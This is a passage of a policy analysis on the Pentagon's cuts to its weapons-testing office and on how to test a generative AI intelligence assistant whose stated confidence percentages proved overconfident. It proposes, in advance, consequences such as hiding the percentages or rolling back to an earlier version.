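Hegseth justified the cuts on grounds of cost and speed. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" at DOT&E that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In November 2025 he also directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements as part of a wider overhaul of acquisition.

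CDAO's leaders make a similar argument about their own reorganisation. In August 2025 the department moved CDAO from the deputy secretary's direct control to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that the change could sideline CDAO's work, but Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it lets the office move "much more quickly".

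The Pentagon is slow to deliver new capabilities. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. GAO also found that the changes at DOT&E had streamlined some processes. The case for speed is stronger for AI, because a vendor may replace a model before a long test of it is finished.

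The critics dispute both the savings and the cause of the delays. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who co-wrote the August letter, complain that the Pentagon has provided no analysis to justify the cuts, and have asked who calculated the $300 million. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Terrill that it was "suspicious" to gut the test office before proposing a huge spending increase. The saving is 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon proposed for 2027. On the delays, GAO believes that programs often begin with unrealistic plans and that testing merely reveals the problem.

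Neither side has proved its main claim. Without the calculation, outsiders cannot check the savings. The warning that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults comes largely from DOT&E's own action officers, who have an interest in their office's size. It describes a risk rather than a known case, but such cases would be hard to find because the people who would have documented the faults are gone. GAO has stronger evidence that the remaining staff have too much work, which is enough reason to doubt that DOT&E would catch a missing question about stated confidence.

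More staff would not settle the matter either. DOT&E documented the P-8A's weakness at hunting submarines, and the Pentagon approved full production anyway.

Congress responded in section 904 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough funding for DOT&E to carry out its duties, including contracts for outside research support. Warren and Norcross argue that the Pentagon is not complying. Even full compliance would pay only for reviewers, since the funding requirement does not oblige a program to measure whether an AI tool's confidence is accurate.

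Speed and oversight need not conflict much for the intelligence assistant. Testers can write the 54 scenarios while the vendor is still building the assistant, and a repeat test after an update needs only about 14. The test will cause a delay if the Army waits until the assistant is ready to field before writing questions. GAO's advice to involve testers early would help prevent this.

### Deciding in advance what a failure changes

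If few outsiders will examine the result, the program should decide the consequences before the trial. An official who can only buy the assistant or cancel it will be tempted to buy it despite a bad result, but a consequence milder than cancellation is easier to impose.

Some rules in Manual 5000.101 are worth copying, although they do not bind a generative tool. Program managers must set criteria that trigger new testing after a system enters service, and testers must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems occur. The plan for the assistant might include these invented rules.

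| Result | Consequence | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant fails the overconfidence criterion | Analysts use it without the percentages and check every answer that goes to the commander | Official who decides on production |
| It fails only the decision criterion | The Army hides the percentages until the vendor redesigns the display | Program manager |
| After an update, the share of answers marked 90% rises by more than 10 points | The previous version stays in use until the new one passes a repeat test | Operational test agency |
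| Monthly checks of field answers show a large decline | The program returns to the last version that passed | Program manager |

In the interrupted trial, analysts answered 73% of questions correctly without the percentages displayed and 76% with them. Hiding the percentages would therefore have reduced the brigade's accuracy only slightly, if at all, and would have removed a figure that was misleading analysts. The Army would still have to decide whether 73% was good enough to justify the assistant.

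The official who decides on production should sign these rules along with the test plan, and anyone who later overrides them should have to explain why in writing. The program should also send every unit that uses the assistant a one-page summary showing the version tested, the number of answers at each confidence level and the share that were right. Analysts in another brigade may never see the full test report, but they need to know whether they can skip checking an answer marked 90%.
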